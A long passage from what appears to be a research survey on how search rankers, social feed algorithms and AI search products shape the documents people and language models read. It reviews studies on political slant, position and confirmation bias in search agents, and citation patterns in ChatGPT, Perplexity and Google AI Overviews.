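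People who saw the labels spent more time on lower results, especially around the sixteenth, where the list switched from one candidate to the other, so the detailed warning seems to have worked partly by changing what people read.

Noticing the slant didn't protect people by itself. Among participants who saw no warning, 8.1% mentioned the slant when asked whether anything about the results had bothered them. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9% in this group and by 36.8% among the rest of them. Awareness may not have caused the larger shift, because participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the slant. People who read more of the top results may have been more likely to notice the slant and also more influenced by it. Among people who saw the warning banner, those who mentioned the slant shifted slightly less than the rest.

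Only alternating the results between the two candidates prevented the effect. That rule makes sense only if the search engine knows which side each page favours and equal time is the right standard. Both conditions are easier to meet in a two-candidate election than in the minimum wage debate, where studies report effects of many sizes and the evidence may not be evenly divided.

### What Google shows and what people choose

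These experiments measure the effects a slanted ranking can have, but they don't measure how slanted real rankings are. Robertson, Christo Wilson, David Lazer and others later audited the Google results that people actually received. According to Northeastern University, the data included 102,114 search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020. Participants' politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, but a more consistent relationship with the results they chose to follow.

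Nature Asia reports that participants also engaged with more partisan content overall than Google had shown them. Unreliable news was rarer in the search results than among the pages people visited, and the gap was largest for strongly right-wing users. The researchers judge that Google contributes little to engagement with unreliable news compared with other routes, such as people going directly to their preferred sites, according to a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google, researchers conclude*.

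The audit is good evidence against the idea that Google shows each user news from their own political side. It doesn't measure whether results slant the same way for everyone, or whether they affect opinions. The researchers scored each news source by which political groups tend to share it, so a one-sided article from a mainstream newspaper would count as mainstream. In Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said the findings don't let "platforms like Google off the hook".

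If people pick the more partisan results from a fairly balanced page, a ranker that learns only from their clicks will gradually favour partisan sources. Correcting for people's tendency to click higher-placed results would not stop this, because the clicks reflect a real preference.

### Ranking a feed by engagement

Social media feeds depend on user behaviour more directly than search does. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes.

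Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with showing the newest posts first. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts the algorithm chose for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without seeing which list each came from. This comparison accounts for whom people choose to follow, which earlier studies of popular posts often did not.

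The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from post to post). Among political posts, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's choices were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own. GPT-4 also rated the posts, with similar results.

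Engagement was a poor guide to what users said they wanted. Overall, they liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the posts in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten posts that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's list. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. The list also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant while reinforcing what they already believe.

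Two details weaken that conclusion. The third list could draw on only about 20 posts per user, and the engagement algorithm had already chosen roughly half of them. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other side that users would have liked. The result also depended on how the researchers broke ties. When they chose the less hostile of two posts that a user liked equally, hostility fell sharply and the share of posts from the user's own side did not increase.

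The ratings measure readers' reactions to single posts within minutes of reading them. With longer exposure, these reactions could add up to a change of opinion, or they could fade.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on the same platform, by then renamed X. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed assigned at random. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

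The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed there. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans emphasise | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
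| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are imprecise because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the Zelensky result runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points, and the intervals for the other two attitudes begin just below one point. To avoid relying on a few selected questions, the researchers also combined all answers about policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). The changes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, but the sample was too small to be sure.

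Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other party. The immediate reactions that Milli and colleagues measured may therefore not build up into lasting hostility. But ranking can affect such feelings under other conditions. In an experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, moving hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds changed how they felt about the other party.

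Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%.

Among political posts alone, the conservative share rose from 31.3% to 34.2%. In the earlier example of a ranker that only leans, this corresponds to a w of about 1.1, similar to the own-lean tendency of ordinary retrievers. A slant this small would hardly matter in one search, but it may matter over seven weeks of daily reading. However, replacing news with activism may have mattered as much as the political lean, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

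The lean could be unintended or deliberate. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. They also cite research finding that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, favoured right-wing content under different owners. That makes an unintended lean plausible, but it doesn't show where the 2023 lean came from.

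### Why switching off did so little

Gauthier and colleagues' main explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so their influence continues without the algorithm.

The researchers tested this by examining participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had never left the chronological feed. In effect, the algorithm had changed the pool of posts from which a later, simpler ranker would draw.

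People who had used the algorithm for years were probably already following the accounts it promoted, so switching it off removed less of its influence. This may also help explain why a 2020 experiment that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on political attitudes.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups already differed, since users had chosen their original feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more often. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results. But the groups may have differed in ways the survey missed, such as a desire for control, and people who seek out a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithmic one. Participants also chose which accounts to follow, so the study shows that following habits and attitudes changed together, but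 not that the new accounts made the attitudes last.

### What could carry over to a model

People scroll through feeds, follow accounts and stay longer when a post makes them angry, but a model that receives ten documents in its prompt does none of these things. Its cutoff is also stricter than a page break, because a few people look at the second page of search results, while the model receives nothing past the tenth document.

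Human clicks can still influence what a model reads. If a search service trained its ranker on clicks, any model that uses the service gets documents that people wanted to open, even if the model would have chosen others. A developer could also train a ranker on the results that a search agent opens, but the agent might favor high-ranked results, which would distort the training data just as it does with human clicks. The developer would have to measure separately how rank affects what the agent opens, because the agent may not examine a list the way people do.

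The voting experiments suggest that a model may be easiest to influence on subjects it knows little about, such as events after its training. They also suggest that warnings would help less when a model can't request more documents. The detailed labels apparently helped people partly by sending them to lower-ranked results, but such a model can only discount the documents it has.

Whether a ranker's effect on a model lasts depends on what the model keeps between conversations. If the model has no memory, replacing a slanted ranker removes its influence from later conversations. But some agents keep notes, saved documents or lists of trusted sites, which could work like the accounts people follow. An agent that found those sources through a slanted ranker might keep using them after the developer fixed the ranker.

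Researchers could test this more cleanly with AI agents than Gauthier and colleagues could with people. They could give identical copies of an agent different rankers for some weeks, then switch all the copies to the same ranker and compare their answers. Because the researchers would assign the first ranker at random, the agents' own preferences couldn't explain a difference. Deleting the saved material from half of the copies would show whether that material made the effect last.

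## How models use the documents they are given

A ranker controls what a model can read, but its effect on the answer depends on the model. One model may adopt any claim in the top document, another may keep its earlier view, and an agent may never open the document.

### Prior answers and new evidence

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model keeps of its earlier view when it receives a proposed answer. Most of their tests used arithmetic. In their example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 137. They compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer before and after it saw the proposal. The study covered twelve open-weight models and more than ten million trials.

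In simplified form, their formula for the change is

odds after = (odds before)ʷ × strength of the evidence

where w is the weight of the prior view. Bayes' rule requires a w of 1. With a lower w, the model discounts its own view before it even counts the evidence, and with a w of 0 its earlier view has no influence.

Suppose a model assigns small job losses from a wage rise nine times the probability of large ones, and is then given a document that favours large losses by a factor of three. With w = 1, the odds fall to 3 to 1 in favour of small losses. With w = 0.4, the initial odds of 9 shrink to 9⁰·⁴, or about 2.4, and dividing by three leaves 0.8 to 1, which makes large losses slightly more likely.

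In the nine models tested most fully on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. It also varied by subject within one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had a w of 0.64 on arithmetic but 0.17 on logic puzzles. No single number therefore describes how much a model relies on its documents.

A low w reduces accuracy when the model was right. Showing models a nearly correct but wrong answer cut their accuracy from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved, though it raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they could almost never solve alone. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a similar failure on factual questions that two models answered correctly on their own. When the supplied text was wrong, the models were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time, even though they were free to use their own knowledge. Having them first write notes on which facts in the text they could confirm or contradict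 raised these figures to 67.0% and 32.2%.

Models adopt some errors much more readily than others. In Kawada and Kellis's trials, Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. Avigad and colleagues found that retrievers also tend to favour documents containing the answer their underlying language model predicts. If a retriever and a reader model both favour the same wrong answer, the retriever may supply it and the reader may be unusually likely to adopt it.

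### Tool results and users' sentences

The same number had more influence as a tool result than as a sentence from the user. In all nine models, the prior weight was lower for tool results (0.00 to 0.44) than for users' sentences (0.30 to 0.85). For Llama 3.1 8B, the weights were 0.11 and 0.51, which in the wage example would shrink a lead of 9 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1 for a tool result and 3.1 to 1 for a user's sentence. Tool results also received a separate boost that didn't depend on the model's earlier view.

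The models seem to respond to what the text implies about where a number came from. Changing the tool's name made little difference, but models accepted wrong answers more often when users wrote "my calculator showed" a value than when they wrote "I believe the answer is" the same value, with a median gap of 18 percentage points. The models could not check whether anyone had used a calculator. Kawada and Kellis compare this to people's tendency to trust algorithms over human judgement.

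Search results often reach an agent through the same channel as a calculator's output, so the agent might give a web page some of the trust a calculator deserves. The arithmetic tests can't show how much.

Models also treat documents differently depending on their source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting details about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred details attributed to governments and newspapers over details from individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. In the arithmetic tests, by contrast, models mostly ignored an identical repeat. A second message that differed from the first still influenced them, though less than the first had. Several reworded copies of a claim may therefore influence a model more than exact duplicates.

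### Recognising an error and using it anyway

Some of Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles were hard to solve but easy to check. On these, all twelve models adopted invalid solutions 93% to 100% of the time. When the researchers separately asked whether the same solutions were valid, and let the models show their working, eleven models rejected at least 90% of them. Whether a model rejected a solution when checking it had almost no effect on whether it adopted that solution when solving the puzzle. Qwen3-32B, for example, adopted every invalid solution even though it rejected all of them when asked to check.

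A model's ability to assess a document is therefore poor evidence that it will use the document well. This may be partly because the models wrote out so little working. On science problems where they could write up to 4,096 tokens of it, ten of the twelve models typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B wrote more, and it adopted wrong answers in 45% of the trials where its working was shortest, compared with 21% of those where it was longest.

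Reasoning can also correct how much weight a model gives to evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes tests in which three Qwen models predicted the next toss from earlier ones. When the models answered directly, a full record of 64 tosses influenced them as much as 17 to 30 tosses should, and a summary of the same record as much as 16 to 107 should. When they reasoned first, both influenced them as much as 58 to 67 tosses should. A statement of the rate without the number of tosses still counted as only 3 to 9 tosses. Similarly, a model can't weigh a study properly if the retrieved chunk leaves out its sample size.

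### Order when a model gets everything at once

Older language models often missed information in the middle of a long input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, checked whether newer ones still do. They gave each model 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B but by only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The gap was larger in some other languages, reaching about 6 points for two DeepSeek models in Arabic. The researchers conclude that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

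According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the advantage of early placement shrinks as the input fills more of a model's context window. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that models relied more on the first documents in a ranked list, but about equally on all positions after the researchers shuffled it. The prompt described the list as ranked, and the first documents were probably more relevant, so relying on them more may have been reasonable.

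Finding one fact is easier than weighing two alternatives. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish a sound research design from a tampered version. They often chose the sound design when the two were presented in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest position effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice still identified the real flaw 92% of the time. Order can therefore change a model's decision even when the model can identify the flaw.

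### Order when an agent searches

An agent that runs its own searches also decides what to open and when to stop. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) studied these choices in ten models, using 1,000 small artificial worlds. Each world had 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory.

In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right answer (Ines Ashdown), two support a wrong one (Maren Morrow), and the rest are irrelevant. The first page of results always contained one document of each kind. The researchers ran every question twice, swapping only the positions of the right and wrong documents. An agent had three actions and could use each one to search or to open a document.

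The main test used 200 of the worlds. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first. For comparison, the third column shows the effect of document order when the model received all five relevant documents in full and didn't have to search.

| Model | Effect when searching | Effect with all evidence supplied | Declined to choose when searching |
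|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |

The effect was clear in nine models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 points. Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. GLM-5's effect was small partly because it often refused to pick an answer. With all the evidence supplied, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

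Some of the difference in this comparison comes from the agent having less evidence, rather than from the act of searching. An agent that used its three actions to search once and open two documents would see one document for each answer, with little besides their order to break the tie. A model given all five documents could see that three supported Ashdown and two supported Morrow. But agents with a limited number of actions do stop early, and a ranker influences which evidence they have by then.

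### Failing to find, to open or to use a document

An agent can miss a correction because its searches never return the right document, because it doesn't open that document, or because it opens the document and still answers wrongly. In the order test, the first page always included a correct document, so only the last two failures could explain errors.

When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a correct document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 opened a correct document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened one in 193 trials and gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. The agents chose what to open, so these differences don't prove that opening a correct document caused the better answers. The search results also included nine-word previews, which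 often revealed the name.

An agent's earlier searches can keep it from finding the right documents. In a separate test with a budget of 12 actions, Xiao and Yu started agents with either a record of ten searches that had followed a dead end or an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record but only 23.5% after the dead end. The dead end lowered the switching rate of seven other models by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points and did not affect MiniMax. Describing the earlier searches as someone else's made no detectable difference. A slanted first page could have a similar lasting effect if it starts an agent on the wrong line of search, although most models in this test recovered most of the time.

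### Starting with a wrong guess

Xiao and Yu also tested what happens when the user suggests a wrong answer. The user named a candidate, added "but I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check. In each world, three firsthand documents from the time supported the right answer and three later documents supported the wrong one. Agents had eight actions.

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The other six models in this comparison, which excluded Fable 5, lost 15 to 44 points, for different reasons.

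GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the opposing documents. Without a suggestion, Luna's searches returned at least one document supporting the right answer in 76% of trials. With the wrong suggestion, this fell to 20.5%, and Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool matched keywords, so it favoured documents that repeated the name when the query included it. As described earlier, models that put their guesses into queries run this risk, although a dense retriever might respond less strongly to the name.

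Qwen3-Next still found opposing documents in 66% of trials, down from 75.5%, but it opened one in only 25.5%, down from 58%. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax found and opened them nearly as often as before, yet became less accurate. MiniMax adopted the suggested answer in 45% of the trials where it had opened evidence against that answer. Some of these errors may come from deference to the user rather than a preference for confirming evidence, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

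The researchers then tried two instructions on six models. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, and the other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with giving the same wrong suggestion without either instruction.

| Model | Seek opposing evidence: opened it | Seek opposing evidence: correct answers | Read both sides: opened opposing evidence | Read both sides: correct answers |
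|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Instructing Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next to seek opposing evidence improved their accuracy about as much as it increased the amount of that evidence they opened. GLM-5 was already opening opposing evidence, so the instruction apparently changed how it used the documents. MiniMax opened more opposing evidence but became less accurate, which a developer who only counted opened documents would have mistaken for success. These tests were exploratory, and a different prompt might have worked better for MiniMax.

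The worlds were far simpler than the web. Half the documents had about 18 words or fewer, the search tool always ranked by keywords, and agents had budgets of 3 to 12 actions. A larger budget would give an agent more chances to recover from a bad first page. Longer documents could make errors more common, because the relevant sentence would be easier to miss.

### Which facts reach the answer

A model given documents from several sides must still choose what to include in its answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with PoliFrameQA, a set of 1,907 questions about American political news. Each question comes with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. Each article alone contains enough information to answer the question.

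To decide which facts counted as biased, the researchers first had GPT-4o-mini answer each question from one article at a time. Software split these answers into single facts and removed any that appeared on more than one side. It then labeled a remaining fact biased if including it could sway a reader, given what the other two articles reported. Of about 71,400 facts, roughly 5,200 counted as biased, though a biased fact can still be true. People agreed only moderately with each other on these labels, and the software agreed with them about as well.

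Each model then answered from all three articles together. Coverage is the share of the unbiased facts that its answer includes, and the bias ratio is the share of the facts in the answer that count as biased. An answer with 20 facts, two of them biased, has a bias ratio of 10%. A third measure is the share of each side's biased facts that the answer repeats.

Among the first five models, GPT-4o-mini covered the most unbiased facts (58.7%) but had the highest bias ratio. Llama 2 7B had the lowest bias ratio (7.6%) and the lowest coverage. The other four models each repeated more of the right's biased facts than of the centre's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but no single model's gap was statistically significant.

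That pattern didn't hold for several newer models, which repeated the centre's biased facts most often on a sample of 500 questions. Qwen2.5-72B repeated 66% of them, compared with 62% of the right's and 54% of the left's. The direction of a model's slant may be a poor guide to its successor's. The bias ratio changed much less, staying between 7.9% and 12.0% across eight models released from 2023 to 2025. In the two families where the researchers compared a small model with one about ten times larger, the larger one repeated more biased facts from every side while covering about as many unbiased facts. None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, and all are well behind current systems.

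Lai and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Asking the models for neutrality or balance lowered the bias ratio slightly, but it also lowered coverage. Training Llama 2 7B to prefer answers with fewer biased facts cut its bias ratio from 7.9% to 2.6%, but coverage fell from 44.7% to 22.8%. The same training cut Qwen2-7B's coverage from 54.0% to 20.6%. The training didn't reward completeness, and the easiest way for a model to include fewer biased facts was to include fewer facts overall.

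The reduction in bias is puzzling because the trained models repeated a larger share of each side's biased facts. An answer that repeats as many biased facts but contains fewer facts in total should normally have a higher bias ratio. The loss of coverage is therefore a firmer finding than the reduction in bias.

A short answer can also hide that the documents disagreed. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small Qwen model pairs of documents with incompatible answers and asked it to describe any conflict before answering. Only 35.3% of its answers did so. In one case, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict. Larger models may disclose more, but when Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models the option to reply that the question "can't be answered", most still chose an answer more than half the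 time.

### When one slant offsets another

The slant of the final answer depends on both selections. The formula from Kim and colleagues given earlier also shows which retriever would balance a particular model. Setting the answer's slant to zero gives

E = −(L + ε) / s

where, as before, E is the slant of the documents, L that of the model alone, s the model's sensitivity and ε the remainder. If L + ε is −0.2 and s is 0.5, the documents need a slant of +0.4. If s is only 0.1, they would need a slant of +2, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. A slanted retriever can therefore offset a slanted model only if s is at least as large as L + ε, ignoring the sign. On political questions, Qwen 2 7B was too liberal and too insensitive for any retriever to balance it.

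The document slant required to bring a model to zero on the political questions varied widely. It was 0.53 in the conservative direction for Mistral 7B and 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 405B. Without documents, the 405B model had a strong liberal slant of −0.81. Since almost evenly balanced documents were enough to bring it to zero, most of the change must have come from ε, the effect of supplying a document at all. The prompt may have contributed, because its instructions were to answer "based on the CONTEXT" when there was a document and to choose the best answer when there wasn't.

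Models followed the documents much more closely when asked to name a public figure, such as a famous athlete. Both the models and the original retriever favoured men. A balanced retriever would still have left the answers slanted towards men, because the three Llama models named equal numbers of men and women only when the documents had a slant of 0.32 to 0.38 towards women, or roughly two documents about women for each one about a man.

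The corpus affects the answer through the retriever. Kim and colleagues built small collections with equal numbers of documents on each side, then changed the proportions. With the original retriever and with one tuned to give balanced answers, the slant of the answers changed in proportion to the slant of the corpus. The tuned retriever also stayed close to balance after small changes to the corpus. With a heavily slanted retriever, the answers no longer changed in proportion to the corpus, presumably because it kept retrieving documents from the side it was slanted toward even when they became rare. Picking at random from the original retriever's top three or eight documents didn't reduce the slant, since nearly all of them leaned the same way.

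These tests measure balance as an average over many questions, so a score of zero could combine answers that are too liberal on some subjects with answers that are too conservative on others. It also doesn't show that any of the answers are accurate. The score applies only to one combination of retriever and model. A retriever tuned to balance Mistral 7B would push the answers of Llama 3.1 405B to the conservative side, so a developer who replaced the model without retuning the retriever could introduce a new slant.

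## What AI search products select

In the experiments in earlier sections, researchers controlled the documents, the retriever or the model. Auditors of commercial products such as ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's ordinary results) control none of these. They see the question, the answer and the citations, but not the candidate pool. They also can't see the whole shown set, because a product may give its model pages that the answer doesn't cite.

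A lopsided list of citations can have several causes. The web may contain more material on one side, or the ranker may favour that side. The company may have licensing deals with certain publishers, and publishers may have tailored their pages to AI search. The list also depends on which queries the model searches for and which results it cites. Auditors can narrow down the cause a little by asking several products the same questions. A pattern that all the products share could come from the web, while a large difference between them points to their indexes, deals, rankers or models.

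### The news behind 65,000 answers

Search Arena is a website where people put a question to two AI search models and vote for the better answer. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 Search Arena conversations from March to May 2025. The answers came from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models and contained 366,087 citations, about 9% of which were to news outlets.

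Yang scored each outlet's political leaning using records of which registered Democrats and Republicans shared its articles on Twitter. Scores run from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). Outlets below −1/3 count as left-leaning, and those above +1/3 count as right-leaning. The percentages in the table are shares of each company's news citations.

| Company | To its 20 most cited outlets | To left-leaning outlets | To right-leaning outlets | Number of outlets cited |
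|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 707 |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 881 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% | 1,430 |

Most citations went to outlets in the middle, and few went to low-quality outlets. OpenAI's models had the smallest lean of the three, at −0.14 (the right's share of citations minus the left's), because they cited few outlets on either side. But their ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning sources was the most lopsided, at 48 to 1, compared with about 20 to 1 for Perplexity.

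The scores also classify some outlets oddly because they depend on which Americans share an outlet's articles. The New York Times, CNN and The Guardian count as centrist, while El País, Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC count as left-leaning. Those last three outlets supply more than a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning citations. Citing an El País article to a Spanish speaker therefore adds to the measured left lean, whatever the article is about.

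### Where the lean could come from

Yang compared answers to English questions while holding constant the subject, the wording and the user's country. The lean remained, so Yang concluded that it comes mainly from the AI systems rather than the questions. But the analysis did not measure which articles were available. If the web has more left-leaning than right-leaning coverage of a subject, a neutral ranker will cite more left-leaning articles.

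Audits of ordinary search have also found that Google shows more left-leaning than right-leaning news, so much of the lean in AI products may come from the search systems they use. Yang describes a supporting test by Jaidka and Furniturewala, which used more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries holding elections. A tool that combined GPT-4o with a news service leaned slightly less left than Google News, but returned more low-quality articles. A ranker that favours reputable outlets could add to the lean if right-leaning outlets have lower quality ratings on average. Retrievers' own political lean is a weaker explanation, because it is small and varies with the politics of the query.

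The concentration of OpenAI's citations needs a different explanation, since the other companies don't share it. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%, while no outlet received more than 4.3% of Google's or Perplexity's.

Licensing may partly explain which news outlets OpenAI cites. By early 2025 OpenAI had announced content deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios, Time, The Atlantic, Le Monde and the Spanish group that owns El País and the sports paper AS. Those eight outlets received 37% of OpenAI's news citations. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, is fifth on Perplexity's list but doesn't appear in OpenAI's top 20.

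The ranker may favour partners, or the index may lack pages from publishers that block OpenAI's software. The deals may also have had no effect, since OpenAI signed them with prominent outlets that any search engine would cite often. Comparing an outlet's citations before and after its deal would help distinguish these explanations.

### Users' votes as a correction

If users disliked slanted or unreliable sources, developers could learn this from their votes. Yang tested the idea on 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. The analysis used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates

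P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)))

where aᵢ and bᵢ are features of the two answers, such as their length or the share of their news citations that lean left. A positive βᵢ means that users tend to prefer answers with more of that feature. Users preferred longer answers, but neither the lean nor the quality of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect.

Training on such votes will give a model a clear signal to write longer answers and little or no signal about sources. An existing slant would then persist because users neither reward nor punish it, though it could change as a side effect if, for example, longer answers draw on different outlets.

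Despite this result, users may still care about the political leaning of sources. Most of the questions weren't political, and the data didn't include users' own politics. If left-leaning users prefer left-leaning sources and right-leaning users prefer right-leaning ones, the two preferences could cancel out in the average. A developer who personalised the product would then detect preferences that Yang's analysis can't, and the product would show each user more sources from their own side.

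Users' clicks do even less to correct a poor choice of sources. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked on a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits. Most people judge the answer without opening the pages behind it, so they can't tell whether better pages were available.

### Fewer links from more places

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's ordinary search with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries covering politics, science, shopping and general questions. The table gives the average number of links per query and the share of linked sites that are among the million most visited on the web.

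| System | Links per query | Among the million most visited |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary search | 10 | 89% |
| Google AI Overviews | 9 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 83% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-4o, always searching | 4 | 86% |
| GPT-4o, searching when it chooses | under 1 | 81% |

On average, 53% of the sites that AI Overviews used were missing from Google's first ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the first hundred. So AI Overviews uses some sites that few people would find by scrolling through the results.

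An AI answer can still use fewer sources than a page of search results lists. Suppose 100 people ask differently worded questions about the minimum wage. An ordinary search engine shows each person ten links, mostly to the same 20 popular sites. An AI product cites three sites to each person, but 150 different sites across the group. The group sees more of the web, but each person, and the model writing each answer, has fewer sources to work from.

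Small sets of documents mislead more often than large ones, even without any slant. In the earlier example, where 40% of documents support a false claim, supporting documents form a majority in 35% of random sets of three, compared with 17% of random sets of ten.

The number of sources depends on the product as well as the model. Huang, Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini with web search cited a median of three sources through OpenAI's API. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, collected answers from the chatbots' own websites and counted an average of 14.7 sources for ChatGPT. The studies also differed in their questions and dates, but an API audit may be a poor guide to what ordinary users get.

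### How different are the sources?

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sites in AI answers with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 questions about the best products in ten categories, such as laptops and airlines. The overlap, which is the number of sites that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro.

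This measure makes the lists look more different than they are. Two lists of ten sites with two in common score only 11%, and an answer that cites three sites, all from Google's ten, scores only 30%. Even so, GPT-4o's median was zero, so more than half of its answers shared no sites with Google's first page.

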